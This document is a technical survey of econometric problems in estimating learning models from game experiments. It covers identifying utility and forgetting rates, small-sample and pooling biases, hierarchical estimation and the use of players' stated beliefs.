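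According to Proposition 2, a researcher can identify the rates of forgetting, the growth of N and the starting attractions from the data without knowing anything about utility. In the simplest case, φ is the same for both actions and N is 1. With λ at 1, the logarithm of the odds of choosing Top over Bottom equals the gap between their attractions, so the researcher can calculate the gap from how often people choose Top. Suppose two large groups of identical people have different histories, which leave them with gaps of 1.0 and 0.2. Both groups then go through the same round, with the same choice and the same move by the opponent. The payoff changes both gaps by the same amount, so any remaining difference comes from the past. If the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.72, φ is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9.

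Utility cancels out of this calculation, so it works even for players who care about their opponents' earnings. However, it requires data on people who differ only in their histories.

The remaining parameters are utility and the weight on forgone utility, δ. In the earlier game, Top pays $8 or $0 and Bottom always pays $3. We can infer from the data how much the chosen action gains on the other after each kind of round, apart from the effect of old attractions. The last two columns give these gains under the learning explanation, where δ is 1, and the dislike explanation, where δ is 0 and $0 has a utility of −3.

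| Her choice | Opponent's move | Gain of the chosen action | If she is learning | If she dislikes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Right | u(0) − δu(3) | −3 | −3 |
| Bottom | Right | u(3) − δu(0) | 3 | 3 |
| Top | Left | u(8) − δu(3) | 5 | 8 |
| Bottom | Left | u(3) − δu(8) | −5 | 3 |

Once the opponent has played both Right and Left, there are four equations and four unknowns (three utilities and δ). His switch from Right to Left raises the gain by u(8) − u(0) when she takes Top, and lowers it by δ times that amount when she takes Bottom. Dividing the decrease by the increase gives δ, which is 8/8 = 1 in the learning column and 0/11 = 0 in the dislike column.

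Once δ is known, the researcher can solve for the three utilities unless δ is exactly 1. When δ is 1, the rows come in pairs with opposite signs (5 and −5, −3 and 3), so two of the four equations are redundant and the researcher can recover only the differences between utilities. A belief learner compares each action with the others, so adding the same constant to all her utilities would not change her choices.

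Proposition 4 extends this argument to the case where δ₀ and δ₁ may differ but φ₀ and φ₁ are equal. This game is then too simple, because it still gives only four equations for five unknowns. To tell the parameters apart, the experiment must contain two sets of payoff pairs, where each pair is what two of a player's actions would earn against the same move by the opponent. The pairs within each set must have exactly one payoff in common. The common payoff must not be the highest in both sets, nor the lowest in both.

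Many games with three or more actions satisfy this condition, since three different payoffs against one move are enough. Symmetric games with two actions don't, but an experimenter can get around that by running several versions with different payoffs. The theorem is practical because anyone can check a planned experiment against it before recruiting subjects.

Proposition 3 applies to any payoff matrix, provided players forget chosen and unchosen actions at different rates. After the first round, the received utility has a weight of 1 in the chosen action's attraction, and the forgone utility has a weight of δ in the other action's. If the same outcome occurs in the second round, these weights become 1 + φ₁ and (1 + φ₀)δ. The two rounds therefore give different equations, which together determine the received utility and δ times the forgone utility. If φ₀ and φ₁ are close, though, the equations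 are nearly the same, and a real sample might be too small to distinguish them.

In the 2021 journal version, utility can depend on the whole combination of actions, and c is a parameter to estimate. Neither version's abstract or summary of results mentions habit, and the 2019 learning rule has no separate term for it. If people have habits, the estimates of utility or forgetting will include their effects.

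### Simulations with known utility

Xie simulated a coordination game to find out how much error comes from assuming the wrong utility function. Action X pays $4 for certain. Action Y pays $9 if the other player also chooses Y and $1 if not. The simulated players are risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of the money, so $4, $9 and $1 are worth 2, 3 and 1 to them.

One set of simulations tested how predictions change when a researcher knows the learning parameters and gets only the utility wrong. Each of 100,000 pairs played for 200 rounds, and players began with a 37% chance of choosing Y. If utility equalled money, half of the pairs would reach the better outcome, in which both choose Y, by about round ten. With the true utility, they learn more slowly and fewer than half get there. Adding 2 to every utility reduces the share further, because most players start with X and a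 higher level of utility makes them more likely to stick with it. The addition doesn't change anyone's attitude to risk. When δ was 1 and both actions faded at the same rate, the extra 2 had no effect, as Proposition 1 implies.

Xie also tested estimation by generating 100 data sets, each with 1,000 subjects playing in fixed pairs for 50 rounds, and fitting the model to each data set in several ways. The table shows the average estimates.

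| Parameter | True value | Assuming utility is money | Right curve, but 2 too high | Estimating utility jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| φ₀ | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| φ₁ | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| δ₀ | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| δ₁ | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The estimated forgetting rates are roughly right even under the money assumption, as expected, because utility cancels out when they are identified. The weights on forgone utility are wrong under that assumption, and a researcher who took the third column at face value would conclude that people dwell on the worse options they turned down and pay little attention to the better ones. Correcting the curvature without also correcting the zero removes this absurd result but leaves both weights too high. Joint estimation recovers both weights and the three utilities, whose estimates average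 0.99, 2.01 and 3.03 against true values of 1, 2 and 3.

Across the 100 data sets, the estimate of δ₀ had a standard deviation of only 0.03 when Xie treated utility as money, compared with 0.14 when Xie estimated utility jointly. Anyone who judged the two methods by their standard errors would therefore pick the wrong one. The larger spread also explains why joint estimation needs so many people. If it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as such spreads usually do, the standard deviation with 40 subjects would be about 0.7, which is larger than δ₀'s true value of 0.5. Salmon's discouraging simulations used experiments of that size.

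Simpler models need less data, provided they are correct. In a further test, the simulated players followed ordinary EWA, with a single δ of 0.5. Joint estimation recovered δ with a standard deviation of 0.03. Assuming that utility is money gave an estimate of 0.39, and using the right utility curve with the wrong zero gave 0.72. In all these tests, Xie fitted a learning rule that contained the one that generated the choices. The tests are good evidence that the method works when people learn in the assumed way, but they can't show whether people actually learn that way.

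### Twelve games in Bonn

To study real behaviour, Xie used an unusually large experiment. *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) had compared five theories of where play settles, using twelve games in which players should randomise. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2011) corrected some errors in that comparison and found that the standard equilibrium theory clearly fitted worst, while the other four fitted about equally well.

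*Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) uses the same data to compare learning models. The 864 subjects, mostly students of economics or law in Bonn, each played one game for 200 rounds. They played in groups of eight, four in each role, and the computer matched them at random in every round. They knew the payoff matrix, and after each round they saw the opponent's choice and their own payoff. Each point was worth 1.6 euro cents, and subjects received about €24 on average.

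The games come in pairs that differ in the level of payoffs, which makes them a good testing ground for the zero point. These are the row player's points in one such pair:

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 7: Left | Game 7: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Down** | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 |

Compared with Game 1, Game 7 gives the row player four more points whenever the column player chooses Right, whichever action the row player takes, and gives the column player four more whenever the row player chooses Up. Belief learners who valued only money, and valued each point equally, would behave the same way in both games. Chmura and colleagues report that row players chose Up 8% of the time in Game 1 and 14% in Game 7. Of the other five pairs of games, three show increases of 3, 9 and 8 percentage points, and two show almost none. Either sensitivity to the level of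 payoffs or diminishing value of extra points could cause such differences, and separating the two requires a model.

Xie first removed subjects who did not seem to be learning, such as those who took the same action throughout. For each subject, Xie ran a regression to test whether the opponent's previous move, alone or combined with the subject's own, helped predict the subject's next choice. Only 463 of the 864 subjects passed this test at the 1% significance level. Xie then fitted the general learning rule, with utility as a smooth curve, and several restricted versions of it to all 463 subjects together.

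| | EWA, utility estimated | General rule, utility is money | General rule, utility estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ (unchosen actions) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| φ₁ (chosen action) | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| δ₀ (forgone utility lower) | 0.78 | 1.78 | 2.60 |
| δ₁ (forgone utility at least as high) | 0.78 | 2.20 | 3.17 |
| Log likelihood | −47,141 | −47,012 | −46,141 |

Statistical tests decisively reject both restricted versions, but the gain in accuracy is small. The likelihoods imply that, over roughly 92,600 choices, the general rule with estimated utility gave the actual choice an average probability of 60.8%, against 60.2% when utility was money and 60.1% for EWA. With this many choices, even tiny improvements are statistically significant. The improvement does seem real, because the general rule also predicted best when Xie fitted the models to the constant-sum half of the games and tested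 them on the other half, and vice versa. A model in which players ignore forgone payoffs and leave the scores of unchosen actions unchanged did far worse, with a log likelihood of −52,405.

The estimated utility curve starts at −0.07 for a payoff of zero points and crosses zero before reaching one point. All payoffs in these games are whole points, so only a payoff of zero counts as a failure. The curve also flattens as payoffs grow, which reflects risk aversion. The first five points are worth about 0.4, and the next five about half as much.

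The general rule's estimates of δ are stranger, at about 3, whereas *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* reports values generally around one half. Taken literally, a value of 3 would mean that people care three times as much about what they missed as about what they got. Xie offers a more plausible reading based on the rates of forgetting. Players keep 92% of the attraction of an action they have just taken, but only 25% of the attraction of one they have not. They seem to judge the action they are using by its long record, and the alternative mostly by what it would have paid in the latest round.

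The sum of the weights over many rounds supports this reading. If an action always pays the same and the player always takes it, its attraction approaches 1/(1 − 0.92), or about 12, times its utility. If she never takes it, its attraction approaches only 3.4 to 4.2 times its utility, despite the large δ. In the long run, these players gave unchosen actions about a third of the weight they gave chosen ones. EWA has to use one rate of forgetting for both, and its estimate of δ from the same choices is 0.78, so the value of δ means little without the rest of the learning rule.

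Habit could account for part of what looks like faster forgetting of unchosen actions. Chmura and colleagues found that subjects repeated their previous choice 74% of the time, compared with about 60% if everyone had randomised independently at the average frequencies for their game and role. Some of the extra repetition is probably learning, and some must come from people favouring different actions. But the rule "do the same again" described 13% of subjects better than any of the four learning models, and Chmura and colleagues suggested adding inertia to those models. Under the general rule, a player will tend to repeat an action with positive utility if the action keeps its attraction while she uses it and loses most of it when she stops. This resembles the fading rule that was so good at copying past choices in Yechiam and Ert's experiment.

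Xie's test for selecting learners favoured the kind of behaviour that the results show. To pass, a subject had to react detectably to the opponent's latest move. Someone who learned slowly from the whole history could easily fail, because their behaviour hardly changed from one round to the next. The remaining subjects were the most likely to respond strongly to recent forgone payoffs, which is what a high δ and a low φ₀ describe. The utility curve is also an estimate for only 54% of the subjects, and the other 46% may value money differently.

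The estimation also assumes that the 463 learners were all alike, which they surely were not. If one person nearly always plays Up and another nearly always plays Down, a model that treats them as the same person can use a high φ₁ to fit the fact that a player who has chosen Up keeps choosing it. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox had already shown that ignoring such differences favours reinforcement over belief learning. Xie acknowledges the problem but pooled the learners because the likelihood already has several peaks when utility is unknown, and allowing for different types of people would have made the highest one extremely hard to find.

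## Errors from short samples and from pooling people

An experiment with 40 people and 40 rounds may be too small to estimate a parameter precisely, even if unlimited data would determine it. More data reduces this error, but adding people does not correct the error that comes from modeling different people as if they were alike.

The best-known warning about what learning experiments can show comes from Salmon's simulations in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, where none of the four methods reliably identified the rule behind the choices. Salmon's later paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, attributes the problem to low statistical power, meaning that the usual tests seldom reject a wrong model. A test's failure to reject belief learning is therefore weak evidence that anyone was forming beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine's (2009) survey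 of learning in games, *Learning and Equilibrium*, cites Salmon's result as one reason for saying little about estimated learning rules.

### Estimates from 30 rounds

The estimates can be poor even when the researcher knows the right learning rule. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, simulated 14 EWA players who met random opponents in games with two actions each. They estimated φ, δ and λ separately for every player and repeated this 200 times, with 30 rounds and again with 1,000. They held ρ and N(0) at their true values because they couldn't estimate either with any precision. The table shows the average maximum likelihood estimates for two of the players.

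| Player | Parameter | True value | 30 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | φ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| | δ | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | λ | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Game with a dominant action | φ | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| | δ | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| | λ | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.47 |

A dominant action pays more than the alternatives whatever the opponent does. After 30 rounds, the player who has one looks like a belief learner who has almost no memory and is very sensitive to payoffs, but all three conclusions are false. The search for the best-fitting values also failed in 165 of the 200 runs for this player, compared with 65 for the player in the coordination game.

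The standard errors did not reliably show how inaccurate the estimates were. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, but in the coordination game the intervals missed it 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the player and the parameter. Minimising squared prediction errors instead of maximising the likelihood did not help much. Playing 50 or 100 rounds did not help much either, and the estimates began to look reasonable only at around 500 rounds.

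Cabrales and García-Fontes trace the upward bias in λ to the shape of the logit formula. Suppose one action always pays $1 more than the other, and a player with no memory takes the better one 80% of the time. Over 30 rounds she should take it about 24 times, which gives an estimate for λ of ln(24/6), or 1.39. Taking it 27 times would raise the estimate by 0.81, but taking it 21 times would lower it by only 0.54. These chance errors don't cancel out, so the average estimate is too high. If she takes the better action all 30 times, no finite λ is large enough. The upward bias in λ probably also explains the low estimates of φ, because the choices determine the product of φ and λ better than they determine φ alone.

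### Play that settles early

The failed searches have a simpler cause. In a short sample, many combinations of parameters may explain a player's choices about equally well, so the likelihood is flat, meaning that it barely changes from one combination to another.

In the game from the earlier sections, suppose the opponent always plays Right and the player has already learned to choose Bottom, which leads by 15. Attractions are totals, and λ is 0.5. If φ is 1, the lead grows by 3 each round. If φ is 0.8, she forgets a fifth of the lead each round and gains 3, so it stays at 15. The chance that she plays Bottom in all of the next 25 rounds is 99.9% if φ is 1 and 98.6% if φ is 0.8. Seeing her do so would shift the odds between the two values by little more than 1%, even though they describe very different rates of forgetting.

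If the opponent now switches to Left and she counts forgone payoffs in full, Bottom's lead takes 18 rounds to disappear when φ is 1, but only three when φ is 0.8. A few rounds after the opponent's play changes can therefore provide more information about memory than a long stretch of settled behaviour. In a game with a dominant action, there may be nothing to disrupt settled play, which helps explain why the estimates in the lower half of the table are so bad.

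Even an endless session may not be enough to estimate λ correctly. If the players in a coordination game never forget, they will eventually settle on one outcome for good. Players with a very high λ usually settle on the outcome that their starting attractions favour, but players with a lower λ sometimes do too. A researcher who sees only one such session will estimate a high λ in both cases. Cabrales and García-Fontes suggest using data from other players and sessions, because some groups with a low λ will settle on the other outcome.

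### Play that never settles

In matching pennies, the difficulty is almost the reverse. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, studied a version in which a player earns 4 for a win and nothing for a loss. After a win, the action she took gains 4 relative to the other action. After a loss, it drops by 4δ relative to the other action. Her reaction to a win therefore depends on λ and her reaction to a loss on λδ, so δ is her reaction to a loss divided by her reaction to a win.

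Standard theory predicts that players will choose each action half the time. A player who does so regardless of what happened reacts to neither wins nor losses, so her δ is zero divided by zero. If she reacts a little, δ is one small, badly measured number divided by another. Ichimura and Bracht found a ridge in the likelihood along which λδ stays constant, so a researcher could double δ and halve λ with little loss of fit. They recommend estimating λ and λδ instead of λ and δ. This makes the best fit easier to find, but it can't recover δ from players who nearly randomise. Their result is a reason for caution about all estimates of δ from games in which players should randomise, including the low ones that Camerer and colleagues plotted.

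### Which parameters show up in bids

In *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, James and Reagle (2013) examined tasks with many more actions. They simulated EWA players bidding in a first-price sealed-bid auction and in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which economists use to measure how much a person values something. In the auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a player names a price and a random draw determines whether she trades and at what price, so naming her true value is best.

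James and Reagle let the players learn for 50 rounds and calculated the probability of every possible bid. They then changed the parameters, kept the random draws the same, and tested whether the probabilities differed significantly from those of a player with δ, φ and κ all equal to 1. In the auction, a player with δ = 0, φ = 0.4 and κ = 0 did not differ significantly, although she ignores forgone payoffs and soon forgets the payoffs she received. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, even choice reinforcement with a perfect memory did not differ significantly from fictitious play at any value of κ they tried from 0.2 upwards.

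The test is fairly blunt. Its threshold is what a statistician would use for about 200 observations, and it compares players only at the end of the 50 rounds. A researcher who fits EWA to every bid has more data. James and Reagle also found that new random draws could change the bidding probabilities more than the parameters did, so the test often classified players with the same parameters as different. This matters less for estimation, as long as the researcher knows the draws each player saw and includes them in the equations.

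James and Reagle were interested in these two tasks because of a puzzle about risk. People tend to overbid in both, which looks like risk aversion in the auction but like a taste for risk in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. An economist who ignored learning would therefore conclude that the same person had opposite preferences. In earlier simulations, James and Reagle had reproduced both patterns with a δ near 0 and a φ near 1, without any change in preferences. It would be a problem if the learning parameters could not be estimated from the same bids that learning explains so well.

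### More rounds or more people

Given a fixed number of choices, a researcher can observe a few people for a long time or many people briefly. Ichimura and Bracht compared these options by simulating choice reinforcement in matching pennies. With a single pair of players, the estimate of the starting attraction was very poor. In one case the true value (multiplied by λ) was 0, but the average estimate was −74 after 50 rounds and still −8 after 500. More rounds can't help much, because the starting attraction soon stops affecting what players do. The estimate of φ varied less with five pairs playing 40 rounds than with one pair playing 200 for seven of the eight sets of true values they tried. The estimate of λ was about equally good either way.

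They conclude that experimenters should recruit more players and have them play fewer rounds. But all the players in their simulations had the same parameters, so pooling their data was harmless. Real people's parameters differ, so pooling their data introduces another error.

### How pooling imitates choice reinforcement

Suppose an opponent always plays Right, so that Bottom pays $3 and Top pays nothing. Everyone in the experiment is a belief learner (δ = 1) who looks only at the last round (φ = 0), and they differ only in λ. Half are careful and choose Bottom 90% of the time, and half are erratic and choose it 60% of the time. Nobody's choice depends on their own earlier choices.

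Even one previous choice can help us guess which kind of person made it. Of the people who have just chosen Bottom, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, are careful, compared with only 20% of those who have just chosen Top.

| Last choice | Share who are careful | Chance of choosing Bottom next |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 60% | 78% |
| Top | 20% | 66% |

In the combined data, people seem to repeat their choices. A researcher who fits one set of parameters to everybody must explain this through the learning rule. With φ still at 0, Bottom leads by 3 after a player chooses it and earns $3, and by 3δ after she chooses Top and misses the $3. To match 78% and 66%, λ must be 0.42 and δ must be 0.52. The researcher would report that people give forgone payoffs about half weight, although they all give them full weight. With 25 people playing 40 rounds each, a standard statistical test would usually reject belief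 learning. With a million people, the test would always reject it, and the estimate of δ would still be 0.52.

The size of the error depends on how much people differ. If the two groups chose Bottom 80% and 70% of the time, the same calculation would give a δ of 0.94.

Wilcox (2006) showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* that this kind of bias can be severe when researchers pool people with different parameters. It tends to favour choice reinforcement over belief learning, both when researchers compare how well the two models fit and when they estimate the weight of each kind of learning in a combined model such as EWA. Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ near one half came from pooled data, so they may well be too low, apart from any error in treating money as utility.

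Pooling can also inflate φ, as it may have done with the Bonn subjects. In the example, a person who has chosen Bottom five times in a row will choose it again 87% of the time, and a pooled model can reproduce this with a low δ and a higher φ.

Even λ becomes hard to interpret. According to *Homogeneity Bias*, researchers shouldn't expect a single λ fitted to a mixed group to stay the same from one game to another. In the example, the average player chooses Bottom 75% of the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.37. If Bottom paid $6 instead of $3, the careful players would choose it 99% of the time and the erratic ones 69%. The average would be 84%, and the pooled λ would drop to 0.28. A researcher might well take this for the diminishing value of money, when each person's λ and utility are exactly what they were. (AI developers who combine judgements from many human raters also have to worry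 about differences between people.)

### Estimating each person separately

One way to avoid pooling people is to fit the model to each person separately. *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information* (Ho, Wang and Camerer, 2008) does this with data from an experiment in which subjects played a centipede game 100 times. In this game, a pot of money grows until one of two players takes the larger share. A player who takes early never learns how long the other would have waited, so she doesn't know exactly how much she would have earned by waiting. Ho, Wang and Camerer tried several assumptions about how players fill in this missing payoff, such as using the last payoff they received from the same action, and all of them improved the model's predictions.

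The individual estimates fell into two groups that differed in κ, which determines whether attractions are averages or running totals. These groups did not correspond to reinforcement learners and belief learners. Worthy, Otto and colleagues draw the same contrast in psychology between a rule that learns an option's average reward and one that learns its cumulative reward. The difference matters when someone has tried one action often and another rarely. If both give the same reward each time, their averages are equal, but the action tried more often has the higher total.

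It is unclear how much to trust the division into two groups. Cabrales and García-Fontes found that 100 rounds were too few for precise individual estimates, although their games had only two actions, and a choice among more actions is more informative. Noisy estimates of a parameter limited to values between 0 and 1 also tend to cluster at those limits, which can make one broad group look like two.

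### Models that allow people to differ

A random-parameter model is a compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a distribution, which the researcher estimates. Suppose someone in the example chooses Bottom five times in a row. A pooled belief model gives this a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%. Lowering δ to 0.52 raises the probability to 28%. A model with two kinds of people averages 0.9⁵ and 0.6⁵ to give 33%, which is correct. A model that includes differences between people can therefore explain the repetition without a lower δ.

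Cabrales and García-Fontes tested this approach on ten simulated sessions of 30 rounds. They drew each player's φ from a hump-shaped distribution centred on 0.5 and gave everyone the same δ and λ. The average estimates of all the parameters were almost exactly right, even though 30 rounds had been far too few to estimate each player's parameters separately. They estimated the shape of the distribution of φ less precisely. One of the two numbers that describe it had a true value of 2 and a typical error of 0.52. The search still failed in 62 of the 200 runs.

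They had also given the estimator a big advantage by specifying the right shape for the distribution and which parameter varied. A real researcher has to guess both. Cabrales and García-Fontes warn, from experience with similar models elsewhere in economics, that even a slightly wrong shape can lead to serious bias. Wilcox finds, more encouragingly, that random-parameter estimators can greatly reduce the bias from pooling even when they are misspecified. The two claims are compatible, because an estimator can be biased and still be much less biased than pooling.

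The number of choices each person makes limits how detailed the distribution can be. If each person makes only one choice, the researcher learns only how often people choose each action, and many different mixtures of people would produce the same frequencies. More choices per person allow the researcher to distinguish more kinds of people, so following the advice to recruit many players for short games can make the games too short.

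Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate the group and its members together. The less informative a person's own choices are, the more her estimate is pulled toward the group's average. Zhang, Chandra and colleagues (2020) applied this method to EWA in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Implementation of the Experience-Weighted Attraction Model*. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses it for people and language models choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards, partly because it can give more robust estimates than maximum likelihood.

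Pooling makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are. Suppose a group's average δ is 0.6 and one member ignores forgone payoffs entirely, so her δ is 0. If her own choices get a third of the weight and the group average gets the rest, her estimate will be 0.4. That may be the best guess from so little data, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know about her. Tests on simulated players also show that estimates are less reliable for individuals than for groups. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports that a hierarchical model recovered 30 of 32 group-level parameters within their 95% intervals. For individuals, it reports only that the correlations between true and estimated values were all above 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that the estimates account for a quarter of the variation between people.

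### Trying out the design on simulated players

Researchers can find many of these problems before they recruit anyone. In a parameter-recovery simulation, they choose parameter values, simulate players with those values in the planned game for the planned number of rounds, fit the model, and compare the estimates with the values they chose. This requires little besides computer time and is now common in psychology.

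Some recent simulations show that a model's parameters can be hard to recover from people's choices. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) tested a model with a learning rate, which measures how far one new result moves a person's expectations. When the true rate was above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with it and depended mostly on how noisy the choices were. The noise itself was easy to estimate. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) tested utility functions of increasing complexity. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.97 with one parameter and 0.44 with nine. The version that best balanced fit against complexity on the real data had seven parameters and a correlation of 0.63, so the usual criterion for choosing a model picked one with fairly unreliable parameters.

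Hunt (2020) found that parameter estimates for a range of learning models were very uncertain in short, simple tasks, because different parameter values often lead to the same sequence of choices. In simulations, Hunt recovered the parameters better after replacing the logit formula with a rule in which the player chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the best action. But this would help with real data only if people made mistakes that way, and the logit's assumption that people make worse mistakes less often is more natural.

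Other designs recover parameters well. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports strong recovery of seven parameters from 200 simulated players who each made 200 choices, far fewer than the 500 rounds Cabrales and García-Fontes needed for three parameters. The hierarchical model probably helped, as did the task, in which the values of the options drift at random so that players can never settle on one for good. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), which sorts travellers into types with different ways of learning, recovered its parameters with almost no bias across 100 simulated data sets.

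The correlation between true and estimated values also depends on how much the simulated players differ. If the estimates have a typical error of 0.3 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.9, the correlation will be about 0.95. With the same error and a standard deviation of 0.3, it will be about 0.71. Researchers who draw true values from a very broad range, as *Automatic value learning* does, may therefore overstate how well their method distinguishes real subjects, if those subjects are more alike. Accurate recovery of simulated values also can't show that real people follow the model.

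If a simulation shows that the planned experiment is too small, the researcher can add rounds. Extra rounds cost money and try the subjects' patience, and adding them assumes that people keep learning in the same way. Salmon's follow-up experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because its results supported the idea that subjects change their decision rule as they go along. An estimate from five hundred rounds might then be a precise average of several rules, none of which anyone used throughout. Adding people instead of rounds avoids this problem but requires a model of how they differ. Estimating utility at the same time as the decision rule requires even more data.

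Changing the game may take fewer resources. In *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, Feltovich (2000) ran a new experiment with games in which one player knows something the other does not. The two families of model still made broadly similar predictions. Cabrales and García-Fontes conclude from his results that experimenters should choose games in which the predictions differ more clearly. In the game with Top and Bottom, this means making sure the opponent sometimes switches to Left after a long run of Right. An experimenter could program a computer to do this, but subjects who knew or guessed they were facing a program might learn differently than they would against a person.

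## Measuring beliefs and risk attitudes separately

Experimenters can ask players what they expect their opponents to do and use a separate task to find out how players feel about risk, so they don't have to infer everything from choices in the game.

Suppose a player of the game with Top and Bottom values $0 at 0 and $3 at 3. If she thinks her opponent has a 25% chance of playing Left, and she values $8 at 8, then Top is worth 0.25 × 8, or 2. If she thinks the chance is 50% but values $8 at only 4, Top is again worth 2. Bottom is worth 3 in both cases, so with λ at 0.5 she chooses it 62% of the time. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she is pessimistic about her opponent or gets little out of the extra $5.

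Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016) point out in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* that experimental economists usually settle the matter by assumption. Some assume that utility equals money and work out beliefs from choices, so they would report a belief of 25% in both cases. Others assume that beliefs are correct and work out utility. If the opponent really plays Left half the time, they would conclude that $8 has a utility of 4 in both cases.

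In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that choices alone can't support this kind of inference when people act on partial information. He illustrates the point with an ultimatum game in which a proposer has $12 to divide. She either wants to maximise her own earnings or cares equally about both players' earnings (her utility is the product of the two amounts). She also holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with her offer. The table gives the best offer for each of the six resulting types.

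| Chance of acceptance | Cares only about herself | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| From 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| From 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split ($6), but two of those four are selfish and fear rejection. An economist who takes every $6 offer as a sign of fairness will mistake those two types for fair ones.

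Manski recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with data on choices. Assuming instead that people's expectations are correct doesn't seem promising. He observes that people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as economists, who often can't learn the true probabilities. The assumption is even less plausible for someone in the early rounds of an unfamiliar game.

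### Asking players what they expect

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, measured players' beliefs in a repeated game. In their main experiment, 28 students played 60 rounds against a fixed opponent, choosing Green or Red each time. Each pair divided 8 points per round. The row player earned 6 if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 otherwise, and the column player earned the rest. Before each round, players wrote down the probability that their opponent would choose each colour.

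A scoring rule gave players a reason to answer honestly. For each prediction, a player received 10 cents minus 10 cents times the square of the probability she had put on the wrong colour. A player who believed that Red had a 70% chance would earn 7.9 cents on average by saying so, 7 cents on average by claiming to be certain of Red, and 7.5 cents whatever happened by saying 50%. A very risk-averse player might prefer the guaranteed 7.5 cents, so measuring beliefs this way still requires an assumption about utility. Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign that players gave this safe answer.

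The stated beliefs were very different from the ones economists usually infer. Fictitious play infers beliefs from the opponent's average past behaviour, which soon settles down, but the players' stated probabilities changed by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next. Players chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for fictitious play and for beliefs based only on the last round. Guessing would have given 50%. Logit models assigned the actual choices an average probability of 54% when they used stated beliefs, and just over 50% when they used any measure based on past play.

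The inferred memory parameter was also unreliable. Nyarko and Schotter estimated how much weight players carry forward from old observations (φ in weighted fictitious play). The individual estimates clustered around 1 when fitted to stated beliefs, as if players remembered every round, but averaged about 0 when inferred from the same players' choices, as if they remembered only the last one. Neither set of estimates is very reliable, because a weight near 1 mostly produces a flat line where the stated beliefs swing up and down, and 60 rounds are few for estimating individual parameters from choices.

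Stated beliefs also predicted choices better than EWA did, even though each player had her own EWA parameters. The average squared error was 0.126 for stated beliefs and 0.198 for EWA, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. But the comparison favours stated beliefs, because each one is measured just before the choice it predicts. A player might also pick a colour first and then state a belief that justifies it. Her belief would then match her choice closely without having caused it. This would fit with the finding that players would have earned slightly more from the scoring rule by reporting the opponent's average past behaviour ($4.43 instead of $4.26).

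### When the question changes play

Asking players about an opponent may make them think harder about him. Nyarko and Schotter ran the same game with 26 other students without asking for beliefs, and concluded that the questions made no important difference. But one of their joint tests rejects the hypothesis of no change (p = 0.0145), and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in such small groups.

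Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, designed an experiment to look for this effect. They used simulations to choose a game and sample size that would reveal a shift towards belief learning. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | $3.80, $0 | $0, $0.20 |
| **Down** | $0, $0.20 | $0.20, $0 |

Fixed pairs played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, players answered no questions. In 46 pairs, players guessed which action the opponent would take but earned nothing for being right. In another 46 pairs, they stated probabilities under a scoring rule like Nyarko and Schotter's.

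The scoring rule significantly changed the behaviour of row players, who could win $3.80, but not that of column players. The unpaid guesses had no significant effect. A belief-learning model implied that row players initially expected Left with probability 0.89 if nobody asked for their beliefs, and 0.45 if they faced the scoring rule. Column players in these two groups chose Left 40% and 35% of the time in the first round. The 0.89 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29, but the journal version of *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* also places the effect in the early rounds. Answering questions about their beliefs seems to have partly replaced row players' need for experience with the game.

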